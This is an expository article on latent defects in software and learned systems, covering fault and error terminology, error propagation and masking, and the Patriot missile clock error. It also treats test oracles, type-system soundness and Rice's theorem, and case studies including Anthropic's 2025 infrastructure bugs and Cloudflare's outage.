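# Ruling out unanticipated latent defects in software and learned systems

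## What makes a defect latent

A latent defect is a fault in a system that no check has reported. In commerce, the term means a flaw that exists when the buyer accepts the goods but that a reasonable inspection would not reveal, and its meaning in computing is similar. A tool that reads code before it runs catches some programming mistakes, and others stop the program partway through with an error message. When neither happens, the program continues with a wrong number in memory, and later calculations build on that number. The mistake lasts until somebody notices it, which may never happen.

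People rely on computers to run cash dispensers, aircraft and radiation therapy machines, so engineers want to know when they can conclude that a system contains no hidden mistakes. The same question arises for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. People can write checks for mistakes they think of beforehand, but mistakes of a kind that nobody thought of are harder to rule out.

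### Fault, error and failure

In dependable computing, the study of when people can justifiably trust the service a computer delivers, "error", "fault" and "failure" have separate meanings, though they are near synonyms in ordinary speech. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, which grew out of discussions that began in 1980.

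A system's state is everything it holds at a given moment, including the numbers in its memory and the data in its files. Users see only part of that state. The service a system delivers is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a *failure* is the event in which that service departs from correct service. An *error* is a wrong part of the state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, such as a wrong line of code. A fault is *active* when it produces an error and *dormant* otherwise. An error is *detected* if a message or signal indicates its presence, and *latent* if it is present but undetected.

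A short function is enough to show all of these at work. Its job is to average a list of numbers, and a careless programmer might write it like this in the language Python:

```python
def average(values: list[float]) -> float:
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(values) - 1):
        total = total + values[i]
    return total / len(values)
```

The loop stops one item early, so the function leaves the last number out of the total but still divides by the full length of the list. Whether the result is wrong depends on the list.

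| List | Correct average | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| [4, "six", 8] | none | a type checker rejects the call before the program runs |
| [ ] | none | the program stops with a division by zero |
| [4, 6, 8] | 6 | the function returns 3.33 |
| [4, 6, 0] | 3.33 | the function returns 3.33 |
| [8] | 8 | the function returns 0 |

The text item never reaches the loop. The function's first line declares that it takes a list of numbers, so a type checker, which compares each value in the code with the kind of value declared for it, rejects a call that contains the word "six". (In Python the programmer has to choose to run a type checker; in Java the compiler checks types automatically.) The fault is in the code that makes the call, and it stays dormant because that code never runs.

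An empty list passes the type checker because it still counts as a list of numbers. The loop does nothing, the total stays at zero, and the final line tries to divide zero by zero. Python stops the program and prints a message that points to the line. The function had no provision for empty lists from the day it was written, but this fault stayed dormant until an empty list arrived, and then the error revealed it immediately.

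With [4, 6, 8], every operation is legal. The total goes from 0 to 4 to 10, and then the loop ends, but the total should have been 18. The 10 is an error in the sense just defined, and it is latent because 10 is a legal value and nothing detects that it is wrong. The function divides it by 3 and returns 3.33 instead of 6.

With the list [4, 6, 0], the computer runs the faulty line and the loop skips the last item as before, but the total is still right because leaving out a zero changes nothing. No part of the state is wrong, so the fault remains dormant. Avižienis and colleagues use the term *activation pattern* for the input that activates a dormant fault. For this loop, it is any list whose last item is not zero, which includes nearly every list anyone would want to average.

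Suppose the function belongs to a program that averages three temperature readings and sounds an alarm if the result is above 5 degrees. The readings are 4, 6 and 8. When the function returns 3.33 it has failed, because its service is to return the average. For the alarm program, that failure is an external fault, and the 3.33 now in its memory is a new error. Because 3.33 is below 5, the alarm stays quiet when it should sound. The alarm program has now failed too, and the people in the building who rely on it get no warning. Avižienis and colleagues call this sequence the chain of threats. An active fault produces an error, the error may propagate until it reaches the service and becomes a failure, and the failure of one component is a fault for whatever depends on it. These steps do not always follow. If the threshold had been 10 degrees, the alarm would have correctly stayed quiet at either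 3.33 or 6, and the error would not have made the alarm program fail.

### Two things under one name

The everyday phrase "latent defect" covers both dormant faults and latent errors. Before anyone calls the averaging function, its bad loop is a dormant fault and there is no error. After the call, there is a latent error, a wrong number in memory or in a file that no check has reported.

The difference matters when someone tries to find or repair the defect. Deleting the "- 1" from the loop removes the fault but leaves every 3.33 that the function has already written to a database. If someone corrects only the database, the loop will produce new wrong numbers. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, accordingly lists both latent errors and dormant faults as things to look for when engineers suspend a service to examine it, and it separates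 recovery into error handling and fault handling. A careful reader can find a fault by studying the code, but to find the wrong number, someone has to compare the stored data with an independent source of the right answer, perhaps the original temperature readings.

Errors can also arise when the code has no fault. For example, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a memory chip and leave a wrong value in the state of a correct program. So even a strong argument that the code is free of faults does not by itself establish that the state is free of errors.

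Engineering standards do not use "latent" consistently. Electropedia's *latent fault* (2024), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the term as a fault that "has not become apparent", and adds that maintenance or a system failure may eventually reveal it. That definition would include both a dormant fault and an active one whose effects nobody has seen. An older entry, Electropedia's *latent fault* (1999), instead defines the term as a failure that goes undetected in normal operation, and gives "dormant failure" as a synonym. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, a dormant failure is close to a contradiction, because a failure is an event and a dormant thing has not yet produced one. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from a chip manufacturer that supplies carmakers, adds a time limit. It calls a fault latent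 if no safety mechanism detects it and the driver does not perceive it within a set interval. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on software in medical devices refers to latent defects "in software code", which can only mean faults. In the same passage, reprinted by ComplianceOnline, the agency calls testing very limited in its ability to reveal them.

### Wear, weakness to attack, and bad management

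A fan blade can be sound for years and then snap, but the averaging function was wrong from the start. *Software Never Fails*, a blog essay from Entropic Thoughts, argues that software cannot fail, because it does exactly what its design specifies from the first use, and any flaw in that design is there throughout. This is a narrower sense of "failure" than the one Avižienis and colleagues use, under which a function that returns 3.33 instead of 6 has failed whether or not anything about it changed. Under either definition, the difference between wear and design flaws has a practical consequence. An engineer can guard against a broken fan by fitting a second one, since two fans seldom break at the same time, but a second copy of the averaging function will skip the last item too.

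Some software defects arrive after release, because people keep changing the software. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports an analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. The agency attributed 242 of them to software, and in 192 of those (79%), a change made after the product's initial production and distribution had introduced the defect. Defects caused by wear can also be latent, such as a crack in a backup valve that nobody opens. A defect is latent if no check has reported it, however it came about.

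A security vulnerability is a fault inside a system that allows something outside to harm it, and it is often a latent defect. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that came to light in 2014, let outsiders read a server's memory with specially built requests, and it had been in the affected versions all along. Once people know about a vulnerability it is no longer latent, but it may be just as dangerous. The Equifax breach of 2017 exposed the data of 147 million people through a known vulnerability that the company had not patched. Some latent defects are not vulnerabilities. The loop in the averaging function becomes one only when somebody can profit from it, for instance a plant operator who learns to report the hottest reading last. A low probability of activation in ordinary use is no protection against such an adversary, who supplies the activation pattern on purpose.

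The word "latent" is also used in the study of accidents. The psychologist James Reason divides the holes in an organisation's defences into active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, traces latent conditions to the decisions of designers, procedure writers and senior managers. Examples are understaffing and an alarm that staff have learned to distrust. These conditions may lie dormant for years before they combine with someone's slip to cause an accident. Reason earlier called them "latent failures", according to Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues, which makes them easier to confuse with latent defects.

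A latent condition resembles a dormant fault, but Reason insists that the decision behind a latent condition need not be a mistake; it may have been a reasonable choice that had drawbacks. In the averaging example, a manager's decision to exempt short functions from code review would be a latent condition, and the loop itself would be a fault. Reason is also more hopeful than most software engineers. He holds that the form of an active failure is often hard to foresee, but that people can find and fix latent conditions before any accident. That may well be true of understaffing, which a manager can see on a roster, but whether it is true of hidden faults in code is disputed.

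### Specifications, oracles and the unanticipated

So far the example has assumed that 6 is the right answer. Whether it is right depends on the *specification*, a statement of what the system should do that is precise enough to check behaviour against. The FDA guidance describes a specification as a document that states requirements and usually gives the criteria for checking whether a product meets them. A specification for the averaging function might require it to return (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n when given n numbers x₁ to xₙ, with n at least 1.

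Without such a statement, it is unclear which line is at fault. Suppose the user wants the average of all readings except the latest, which may still be changing. Then the loop is correct, the final line is wrong because it should divide by n − 1, and the right answer for [4, 6, 8] is 5. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which leaves room for disagreement about what caused it.

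Specifications can be faulty too. The one above excludes empty lists but doesn't define what should happen if the program receives one anyway. For this reason, Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is meant to do, not by its written specification. They note that when a program follows its specification but delivers something its users cannot accept, people may recognise the failure only from its consequences.

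Checking a run against a specification requires an *oracle*, something that decides whether the output was right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and allows it to be partial, giving a verdict on some runs and none on others. The survey calls an oracle implicit if it detects obvious trouble such as a crash, which is enough for the empty list. Rejecting 3.33 requires an oracle with access to the right answer, or at least to some property of it, such as lying between the smallest and largest numbers in the list. According to the survey, the oracle is usually a person, since most testers in industry have no formal specification to consult and must judge the results by hand.

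An *unanticipated* defect is a defect of a kind for which nobody wrote a check, a test or a proof obligation (a statement that someone must prove before accepting the program). A defect can be anticipated in this sense even if nobody imagined the particular mistake. For example, a single test that checks for a result of 6 on [4, 6, 8] would catch the loop that skips the last item, a loop that skips the first, and many mistakes the tester never thought of, so all of these count as anticipated.

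Whether a defect is anticipated is separate from how often it is active. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most of the faults remaining in large and complex software are *elusive*, meaning that they become active only under complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests, which seldom occur and are hard to reproduce. But some rare problems are anticipated. Bits seldom flip in memory chips, for example, yet engineers build error-correcting memory to deal with those flips. The bad loop is active on almost every list, but it is unanticipated if nobody ever compares the function's results with anything.

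A defect is unanticipated if no check is designed to catch it, which is different from being undetected so far. A tester might write a check that compares the function's output with the true average, but try it only on [4, 6, 0], where the two agree. That defect is anticipated but undetected, and a better choice of list would reveal it. The fault with empty lists is similar until the function first receives one, because Python already checks for division by zero. Running the existing checks more will not reveal an unanticipated defect unless its effects happen to trigger a check written for another purpose.

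Engineers of critical systems try to shrink this category by listing in advance the classes of fault they expect, and Avižienis and colleagues include such a list in a system's dependability specification. They also observe that omitting a class that later turns up in use is itself a fault in the list. What, then, could justify concluding that a system has no latent defects of the kinds missing from the list? Would that justification, if there is one, also apply to learned systems, whose behaviour no programmer wrote down?

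## How an undetected error spreads, grows or disappears

Some errors grow until somebody notices them. A wrong value in memory feeds later calculations, those produce more wrong values, and eventually one is bad enough to notice. Other errors stay the same size for as long as the system runs, and many vanish within a few lines of code while the fault that caused them remains. Years of service without a visible failure are therefore weaker evidence that old software has no defects than they would be if every error grew until it became visible.

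### From a faulty line to a wrong output

A fault can sit in code that runs every day and still never show in the output. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, proposed estimating how likely this is from three probabilities. The letters stand for propagation, infection and execution. *Execution* means that the computer runs the faulty code, *infection* that the state becomes wrong as a result, and *propagation* that the wrong state changes the output. All three have to happen in the same run, so

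P(wrong output) = P(execution) × P(infection, given execution) × P(propagation, given infection).

Each probability covers only the runs in which the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying the probabilities is valid even when the three conditions are not independent.

The alarm program averages three temperature readings with the faulty loop and should sound when the average is above 5 degrees. Suppose it normally relies on one good thermometer and calls the averaging function in only one check out of ten, so the probability of execution is 0.1. Suppose also that each reading is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9. When the loop runs, the state becomes wrong if the last reading is not zero, which has probability 0.9.

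There are 1,000 possible triples of readings, and in 900 of them the last reading is not zero. In 292 of those 900, the true average is above 5 but the function's result is not, so the alarm fails to sound when it should. The opposite error can't occur, because leaving out a reading never raises the total. The probability of propagation is therefore 292/900, or 0.324. The product of the three probabilities is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.324 = 0.029, so about one check in 34 goes wrong.

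If the alarm's threshold is raised from 5 degrees to 8, only 10 triples have a true average above it. The faulty function misses all of them, so the probability of propagation falls to 10/900, or 0.011, and the alarm goes wrong in one check out of 1,000. The loop still puts wrong totals in memory just as often, but nearly all of them no longer change the result of the comparison that follows.

Real readings would not be spread so evenly, and different readings would give different probabilities. Even a wrong output may go unnoticed, since an alarm may be silent because the room is cold or because the function is broken.

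### Errors that add up, multiply or level off

Some errors feed back into the calculation that produced them, as in a clock, a running total or an account balance. How they grow depends on what each step does to the error already there. Let eₙ be the size of the error after n steps, d the new error that each step adds, and a the factor by which a step scales the old error:

eₙ₊₁ = a·eₙ + d, with e₀ = 0.

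If a is 1, the error after n steps is n·d. Otherwise it is d(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1). When a is between 0 and 1, the error levels off at d/(1 − a).

| Factor a | Error after 10 steps | Error after 100 steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5d | 10d | a display that mixes nine-tenths of its old value with one-tenth of each new reading |
| 1 | 10d | 100d | a clock that loses the same amount at every tick |
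| 1.1 | 16d | about 138,000d | a debt at 10% yearly interest, to which the bank adds the same wrong charge each year |

The premise fits the debt best, because an error that multiplies soon becomes absurd and somebody complains. It fits the display worst, because the error there stops growing. If the thermometer reads one degree too high, each step adds a tenth of a degree of error, but the total levels off at one degree, so its growth won't alert anyone. Errors can also spread outside a program's own state, for instance when somebody trains a model on data that contain them. In a long task, the outcome depends on how often a step goes wrong and whether later steps correct it.

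On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. An Army Patriot air defence system guarding the nearby air base did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the system's software handled time.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the software converted that count into seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers, which hold the numbers it is calculating with, had only 24 bits. The software therefore used a number slightly below one-tenth, and the time it calculated was slightly too low.

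According to the official figures, the calculated time was 0.3433 seconds short after 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds. The clock had ticked 3,600,000 times by then, so the calculation lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. Binary arithmetic gives the same number. If one of the 24 bits holds the sign, 23 are left for the fraction, and 0.1 × 2²³ is 838,860.8. The register drops the final 0.8, and 0.8/2²³ is about 0.000000095.

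This mattered because of how the Patriot followed a target. After the radar first detected a Scud, the software predicted where the missile would appear next and processed only the signals from a window around that place, called the range gate. An error in the time moved the window. The shift was proportional to the target's speed and to the time since the system was last switched on, as GAO calculated:

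| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

At about 20 hours the target fell outside the window. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The Patriot's clock error grew until it had a visible effect, but it would not have done so under the system's intended use. The Army had designed the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. Switching it off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset both the clock and the error to zero. If the system had been used that way, the fault could have stayed in the software indefinitely without causing a missed interception. The war changed the pattern of use because the batteries now stood in fixed positions.

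Before the failure, the growing error was visible only in recorded data. Israeli crews ran data recorders on their Patriots, but American commanders had decided against using them for fear that they would shut the system down. On February 11, the office in charge of the software received the Israeli data, which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50%, the point at which tracking fails, after 20 hours, but according to GAO the officials did not use the data to work out how long the system could run. They released corrected software on February 16, and on February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26.

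### Errors that disappear

Masking occurs when an error or its effects disappear before reaching the output. *Squeeziness* (Clark and Hierons, 2011) gives a two-line program as an example. The first line should add 2 to a number x, but the faulty version multiplies x by 3. If the result is positive, the second line replaces it with its remainder after division by 4. For x = 3, the correct program computes 5 and the faulty one 9, but both leave a remainder of 1, so the error is masked. For x = −5, the results are −3 and −15, which the second line leaves unchanged, so the outputs differ.

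Clark and Hierons call it a *collision* when later code turns two different states into the same output. Masking requires a collision. In their example, a collision happens for every odd number from 3 upwards, so a tester who tries 3, 5, 7 and 9 will get four correct answers from a faulty program.

*Squeeziness* measures the risk of collisions by the information that the later code loses. It is the entropy of a program's input minus the entropy of its output. The entropy of a quantity, in bits, is H = −Σ p·log₂ p, where the sum runs over its possible values and p is the probability of each. This is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out the value. *An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability* (Patel, Hierons and Clark, 2022) gives the example of a program that multiplies the numbers rolled on two dice. The 36 equally likely rolls carry 5.17 bits,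 but the 18 possible products, which are not equally likely, carry only 4.04 bits, so the program loses 1.13 bits.

The alarm loses far more information. Its three readings carry just under 10 bits, and its output is a yes or a no. With the threshold at 5 degrees, a correct alarm sounds for 352 of the 1,000 triples, and its output carries 0.94 bits. With the threshold at 8 degrees, it sounds for 10 triples, and its output carries 0.08 bits. This drop is consistent with the fall in the probability of propagation from 0.324 to 0.011.

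In *Software Robustness* (2021), Petke, Clark and Langdon propose a general theory of why some errors disappear. They hold that a disruption can fail to propagate only if the subsequent code loses entropy, and that the more entropy it loses, the more likely the disruption is to vanish. They also point out that researchers in testing, security and reliability have studied this phenomenon under different names, which may be one reason estimates of its frequency are hard to compare.

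Many of those estimates come from *mutants*, copies of a program in which a tool has deliberately put one small fault. Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation*, ran 7,140,000 test cases on 30 programs and found that, on average, one test in ten produced a wrong state that never reached the output. Two of their five entropy measures had a rank correlation near 0.95 with how often this happened. Patel and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the squeeziness of a whole program and the rate of masking, in 18 C programs with a total of fewer than 700 lines. They had wanted to include 113 more, but the tool could not produce usable mutants for many of those, and others took too long to run. The theory is well supported in small programs but little tested in large ones.

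In *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs with Real Faults* (2020), Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues studied 386 bugs that developers had found and fixed in six open-source projects. They ran the faulty and fixed versions of each method (Java's word for a function) on the same inputs and compared the two states at matching points. The fault changed the method's visible result in 139,010 of 258,372 runs of the faulty code. In the other runs the state never became wrong, so they found no case in which an error arose inside the method and then disappeared.

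When the same team put mutants into a sample of these methods, 3.7% of runs masked the error. When they ran a whole program, a tool that compresses JavaScript files, masking also occurred with real faults in 60 of 528 runs (11.4%). That rate depends heavily on one bug, which accounted for 41 of the 60 runs.

The likely explanation is that masking requires code after the fault, and short methods have little of it. In 35% of the methods, the repair changed a return statement or added an early exit, so no code remained between the fault and the result. Jahangirova and colleagues suspect that Java programmers' habit of splitting work into short methods makes masking rarer in Java than in other languages. Their collection is also biased because it consists of bugs that somebody noticed, and faults whose errors nearly always vanish are the least likely to be noticed.

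In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) disturbed correct programs while they were running. They used ten Java programs of 42 to 568 lines, including a sorting routine, a Sudoku solver and two encryption programs from a widely used library. In each run they changed one value once, either by adding 1 to a whole number or by flipping a true/false value. Across runs, they covered every suitable place in the code and every time the program reached that place, for a fixed set of inputs. Each program had an oracle, a check that could judge whether the whole output was correct. For the compression program, for example, decompressing the result had to give back the original text.

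Of 2,917,701 disturbed runs, 1,977,199 (67.76%) still gave a completely correct output. Averaged over the ten programs, the figure was 66% after adding 1 and 37% after flipping a true or false. The programs differed a great deal:

| Program | Still correct after adding 1 to a number | Still correct after flipping a true or false |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector for images | 94% | 72% |
| Root finder for equations | 90% | 84% |
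| Sorting | 77% | 47% |
| Compression | 76% | 0.8% |
| MD5, which computes a fingerprint of a text | 29% | 0.9% |

Danglot and colleagues then examined the most tolerant places by hand to find out why. The sorting routine picks one item to compare the others with, and it sorts correctly whichever item it picks. The root finder repeats its calculation until the answer is good enough, so a disturbance usually only adds a few rounds. The edge detector averages brightness over neighbouring pixels, which removes the effect of one pixel that is slightly too bright. In the Sudoku solver, adding 1 to the size of a table left an unused row, while subtracting 1 made every run fail.

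Some of the tolerance came from the choice of inputs. The MD5 program could skip several rounds of a loop without harm when the text was 100 characters long, but with 10,000 characters the result was wrong. For this reason, Danglot and colleagues say that their figures may be too high. They also changed a value only once per run, while a faulty line of code can produce a new error each time it runs. Two-thirds is the rate for a single wrong value in a small program with a well-defined answer, and the rate for a persistent fault could be much lower. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that errors generally spread until they become visible, because most of the changed values left no trace in the output.

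### A compiler bug behind a workaround

In August and September 2025, three faults overlapped in the systems that run Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The model had not changed, and all three faults were in the ordinary software and settings around it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how they arose and why the company took weeks to find them.

On August 5, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. Those servers gave worse answers. On August 29, a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers unintentionally misrouted many more requests, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got one bad answer after another while others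 saw nothing unusual. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted.

The twentyfold rise came from an unrelated change, not from accumulation. Until then, the error had stayed at a low level for more than three weeks. The Patriot's error likewise became dangerous after a change, when the Army started leaving the system running for days.

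Another fault was a wrong setting that went live on August 25 on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to words that didn't belong in the answer, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the reply. Engineers found this one fairly quickly and reversed the change on September 2.

The remaining fault had been hidden since the previous year. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and then choosing among the most likely. In December 2024, engineers noticed that on TPUs the most probable token was sometimes excluded from the choice. They put in a workaround but found the cause only much later. The compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, had converted some 16-bit calculations to 32 bits for speed, so two parts of the calculation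 ran at different precision and could rank different tokens first.

On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed a proper repair for the precision problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault, in a fast approximate method for picking out the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only when the servers grouped requests in certain sizes and only for some model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed that the fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4, and later did the same for two other models that may have been affected. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which ran slightly slower.

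Anthropic's checks before release included benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial on a small group of users. They missed the damage, partly, Anthropic says, because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A stray word in the third sentence need not change the conclusion, so a benchmark that scores only the conclusion can give the answer full marks, which masks the error. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began to complain in early August, but at first the company could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback.

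Some engineers outside Anthropic thought it had drawn the wrong lesson. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who said the company seemed to lack unit tests, the small automatic tests that check one function at a time. He also noted that the published test for the compiler bug only prints its results, and that the company's main remedy was more evaluations of the model. The criticism has merit because a computer can check the token-picking function's output against a right answer, before the model has any chance to recover from an error. But a unit test would have caught the bug only if it included one of the request sizes that triggered it.

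Masking makes a defect harmless for now but harder to find. When the alarm's threshold goes from 5 to 8 degrees, wrong outputs become about thirty times rarer, so anyone who judges the program by its alarms will wait about thirty times as long to see one. The loop is still wrong, and if somebody later lowers the threshold, the missed alarms will return at the old rate, just as the compiler bug resurfaced when Anthropic's engineers removed their workaround. A long quiet period may mean that no fault exists or that later code is absorbing a fault's effects, and it is impossible to tell which from the output alone.

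One way to catch an error is to check intermediate values, before later code can hide it. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend this for tests of whole systems. Inside the averaging function, a check that compared the total with the readings would catch the bad loop at any threshold, but only if somebody had thought to add it.

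## Why a missing check is the real difficulty

Programmers usually rank mistakes by when they come to light. A mistake that a type checker rejects takes minutes to correct, a crash takes longer, and a wrong number that nobody sees can do harm for years. An argument with five premises explains the ranking, and also why unanticipated defects are the worst case:

1. A check can catch a defect only if somebody has stated a property to check.
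2. A sound type system excludes a stated class of faults for every input.
3. A check that operates while the program runs cannot prevent a fault, but it makes the resulting error visible.
4. A latent error violates only the intended behaviour of the system, which people often do not write down.
5. So no finite list of checks covers the defects that nobody thought of.

Each premise is close to true, but the exceptions change what follows from them.

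### Checking an answer that nobody knows

The first premise is almost true by definition, because a check that rejects 3.33 as the average of 4, 6 and 8 must compare it with something. Barr and colleagues call the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones the *oracle problem*. It is worst for programs that people write because they do not know the answer, such as a simulation of next week's weather.

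A check can often do without the right answer, though. Several generic oracles work for many kinds of program, and the faulty averaging function, which leaves out the last item, fails most of them:

| Check | Result for the faulty loop on [4, 6, 8] | A mistake that passes |
|---|---|---|
| compare with a second, independently written function | 3.33 against 6, so it fails | one that both programmers made |
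| reverse the list and compare | 3.33 against 4.67, so it fails | doubling the total |
| add 1 to every reading | the result rises by 0.67 when it should rise by 1, so it fails | returning the largest reading |
| require a result between the smallest and largest readings | 3.33 is below 4, so it fails | returning the largest reading |
| store the result with a checksum | it passes | any error made before storage |

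Testers call the second function a *pseudo-oracle*. Many teams use the previous release of their own program as one, which catches new faults but misses those already in the previous release. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems run several versions at once and choose the output by vote.

Reversing the list and adding 1 are examples of *metamorphic relations*, which connect the results of different runs of the same program. A program that computes eˣ should satisfy eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1 for any a, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct value of eᵃ. The relations need not involve arithmetic. Barr and colleagues describe testing search engines by checking that a search for "A or B" returns at least as many pages as a search for "A", as it should.

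A *checksum* is a short number calculated from a piece of data and stored beside it. If a bit flips in storage, recalculating the checksum gives a different number. A checksum can reveal later damage to 3.33, but not whether 3.33 was right to begin with.

Some tools infer properties automatically. Daikon, for example, runs a program on many inputs and keeps the statements about its variables that were true every time. Because it infers these rules from what the program does, it can record the effects of a fault as a rule. People can remove the bad rules, but in one experiment that Barr and colleagues cite, people misjudged half of the incorrect ones.

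Somebody still has to state a property to check, but it can be much simpler than the right answer. Even a crash, which seems to need no specification, counts as a failure only because people assume that programs should not crash. Barr and colleagues point out that this assumption is false for some programs, such as those designed to find crashes.

### What a type checker can promise

The second premise rests on proofs that type systems are sound. A type system is a set of rules that give each expression in a program a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers", and the checker rejects any program that breaks them. To prove a type system sound, its designers usually show two things. First, when a program that obeys the rules takes one step, what remains to be run still obeys them. Second, a program that obeys the rules either has finished or has a next step that the language defines, so it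 is never stuck trying to divide a word by a number. Together, these facts guarantee that a program that obeys the rules won't get stuck after any number of steps, whatever the input.

The checker pays for this by rejecting some harmless programs:

```python
if 1 > 2:
    average([4, "six", 8])
```

The call never runs, so it can do no harm, but a type checker still reports an error because it analyzes the program's text without trying to determine which parts will run.

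The guarantee covers only the stated class. Most type systems permit division by zero, and the loop that skips the last item obeys every rule because 3.33 and 6 are both numbers. Programmers can enlarge the class by declaring more types. For instance, if Celsius and Fahrenheit readings have different types, the checker will reject code that averages the two, which would otherwise produce a plausible but wrong number. The guarantee also depends on the soundness proof being correct, and researchers have found mistakes in the definitions of many languages whose type systems were supposed to be sound.

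Some of the faults in the class would cause latent errors. In C, a loop that sums a list but runs one item too far may add whatever lies next in memory to the total and carry on. A safe language either rejects such code or stops the program at that point. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, the computer scientist Daniel Jackson counts earlier, less damaging failures among the main benefits of strong typing. Strong typing also keeps one part of a program from overwriting another's memory, so an engineer can sometimes ignore most of the code when checking a critical part.

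### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no tool can check every program for correctness the way a type checker checks types. His theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not of what its code looks like. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether an arbitrary program has it.

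To see why, suppose that somebody has built a tool that decides, for any function, whether it returns the right average for every non-empty list. Take any program `a` and any input `i`, and write a new function:

```python
def t(values):
    a(i)
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

`t` returns the right average for any list if `a` finishes on `i`, and never returns anything if `a` runs forever. The tool's verdict on `t` would therefore show whether `a` finishes on `i`. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can settle that question for all programs and inputs, because someone could use it to write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The tool therefore cannot exist, and the same argument applies to checking programs that compute payrolls or square roots.

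People sometimes take the theorem to mean that nobody can prove a program correct. It rules out one method that works for all programs, and it leaves several other routes open:

- Somebody can prove that one particular program is correct. The averaging function with its loop repaired is an easy case.
- A language can accept only programs that come with enough extra information for a machine to check them. Type declarations are a modest version of this.
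- A tool can give up on always being right. If it must never pass a bad program, it has to reject some good ones, as type checkers do.
- A system with finite memory has finitely many states, so in principle a computer could examine them all. In practice a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states, and the method works only for small systems or simplified models.

Tools that reject good programs can also make real defects easier to miss. Jackson reports that Alex Aiken, a computer scientist, used an unsound tool to find errors in code that people had already examined with a sound one. The sound tool had produced so many false alarms that its users missed the real defects among them.

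### Failing fast

An *assertion* is a line of code that states something that should be true at that point and stops the program if it is not. An assertion after the averaging loop could check that the result lies between the smallest and largest readings. In *fail-fast* design, programmers put such checks throughout a system so that it stops at the first sign of a wrong state, before the error can spread.

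There is some evidence that leaving assertions switched on in released software reduces silent failures, in which a system breaks one of its guarantees without a crash or an error message. Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, sampled user-reported failures in nine widely used systems that each run across many machines. On average, 39% of the failures were silent. The database MongoDB, whose developers leave assertions on in the version that customers run, had the lowest share, at 20%. This is only one system, but the effect is plausible because an assertion turns a silent failure into a crash.

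An accident at Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, allows a closer comparison because the same bad file reached two versions of the same program. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file of traits to consider, which a database query regenerates every five minutes. On November 18, 2025, a change to the database's permissions made the query return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the file's size (Cloudflare, 2025).

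The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling program had a limit of 200 traits, well above the 60 or so in normal use. When the file exceeded the limit, the program stopped, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors, while other websites were unaffected.

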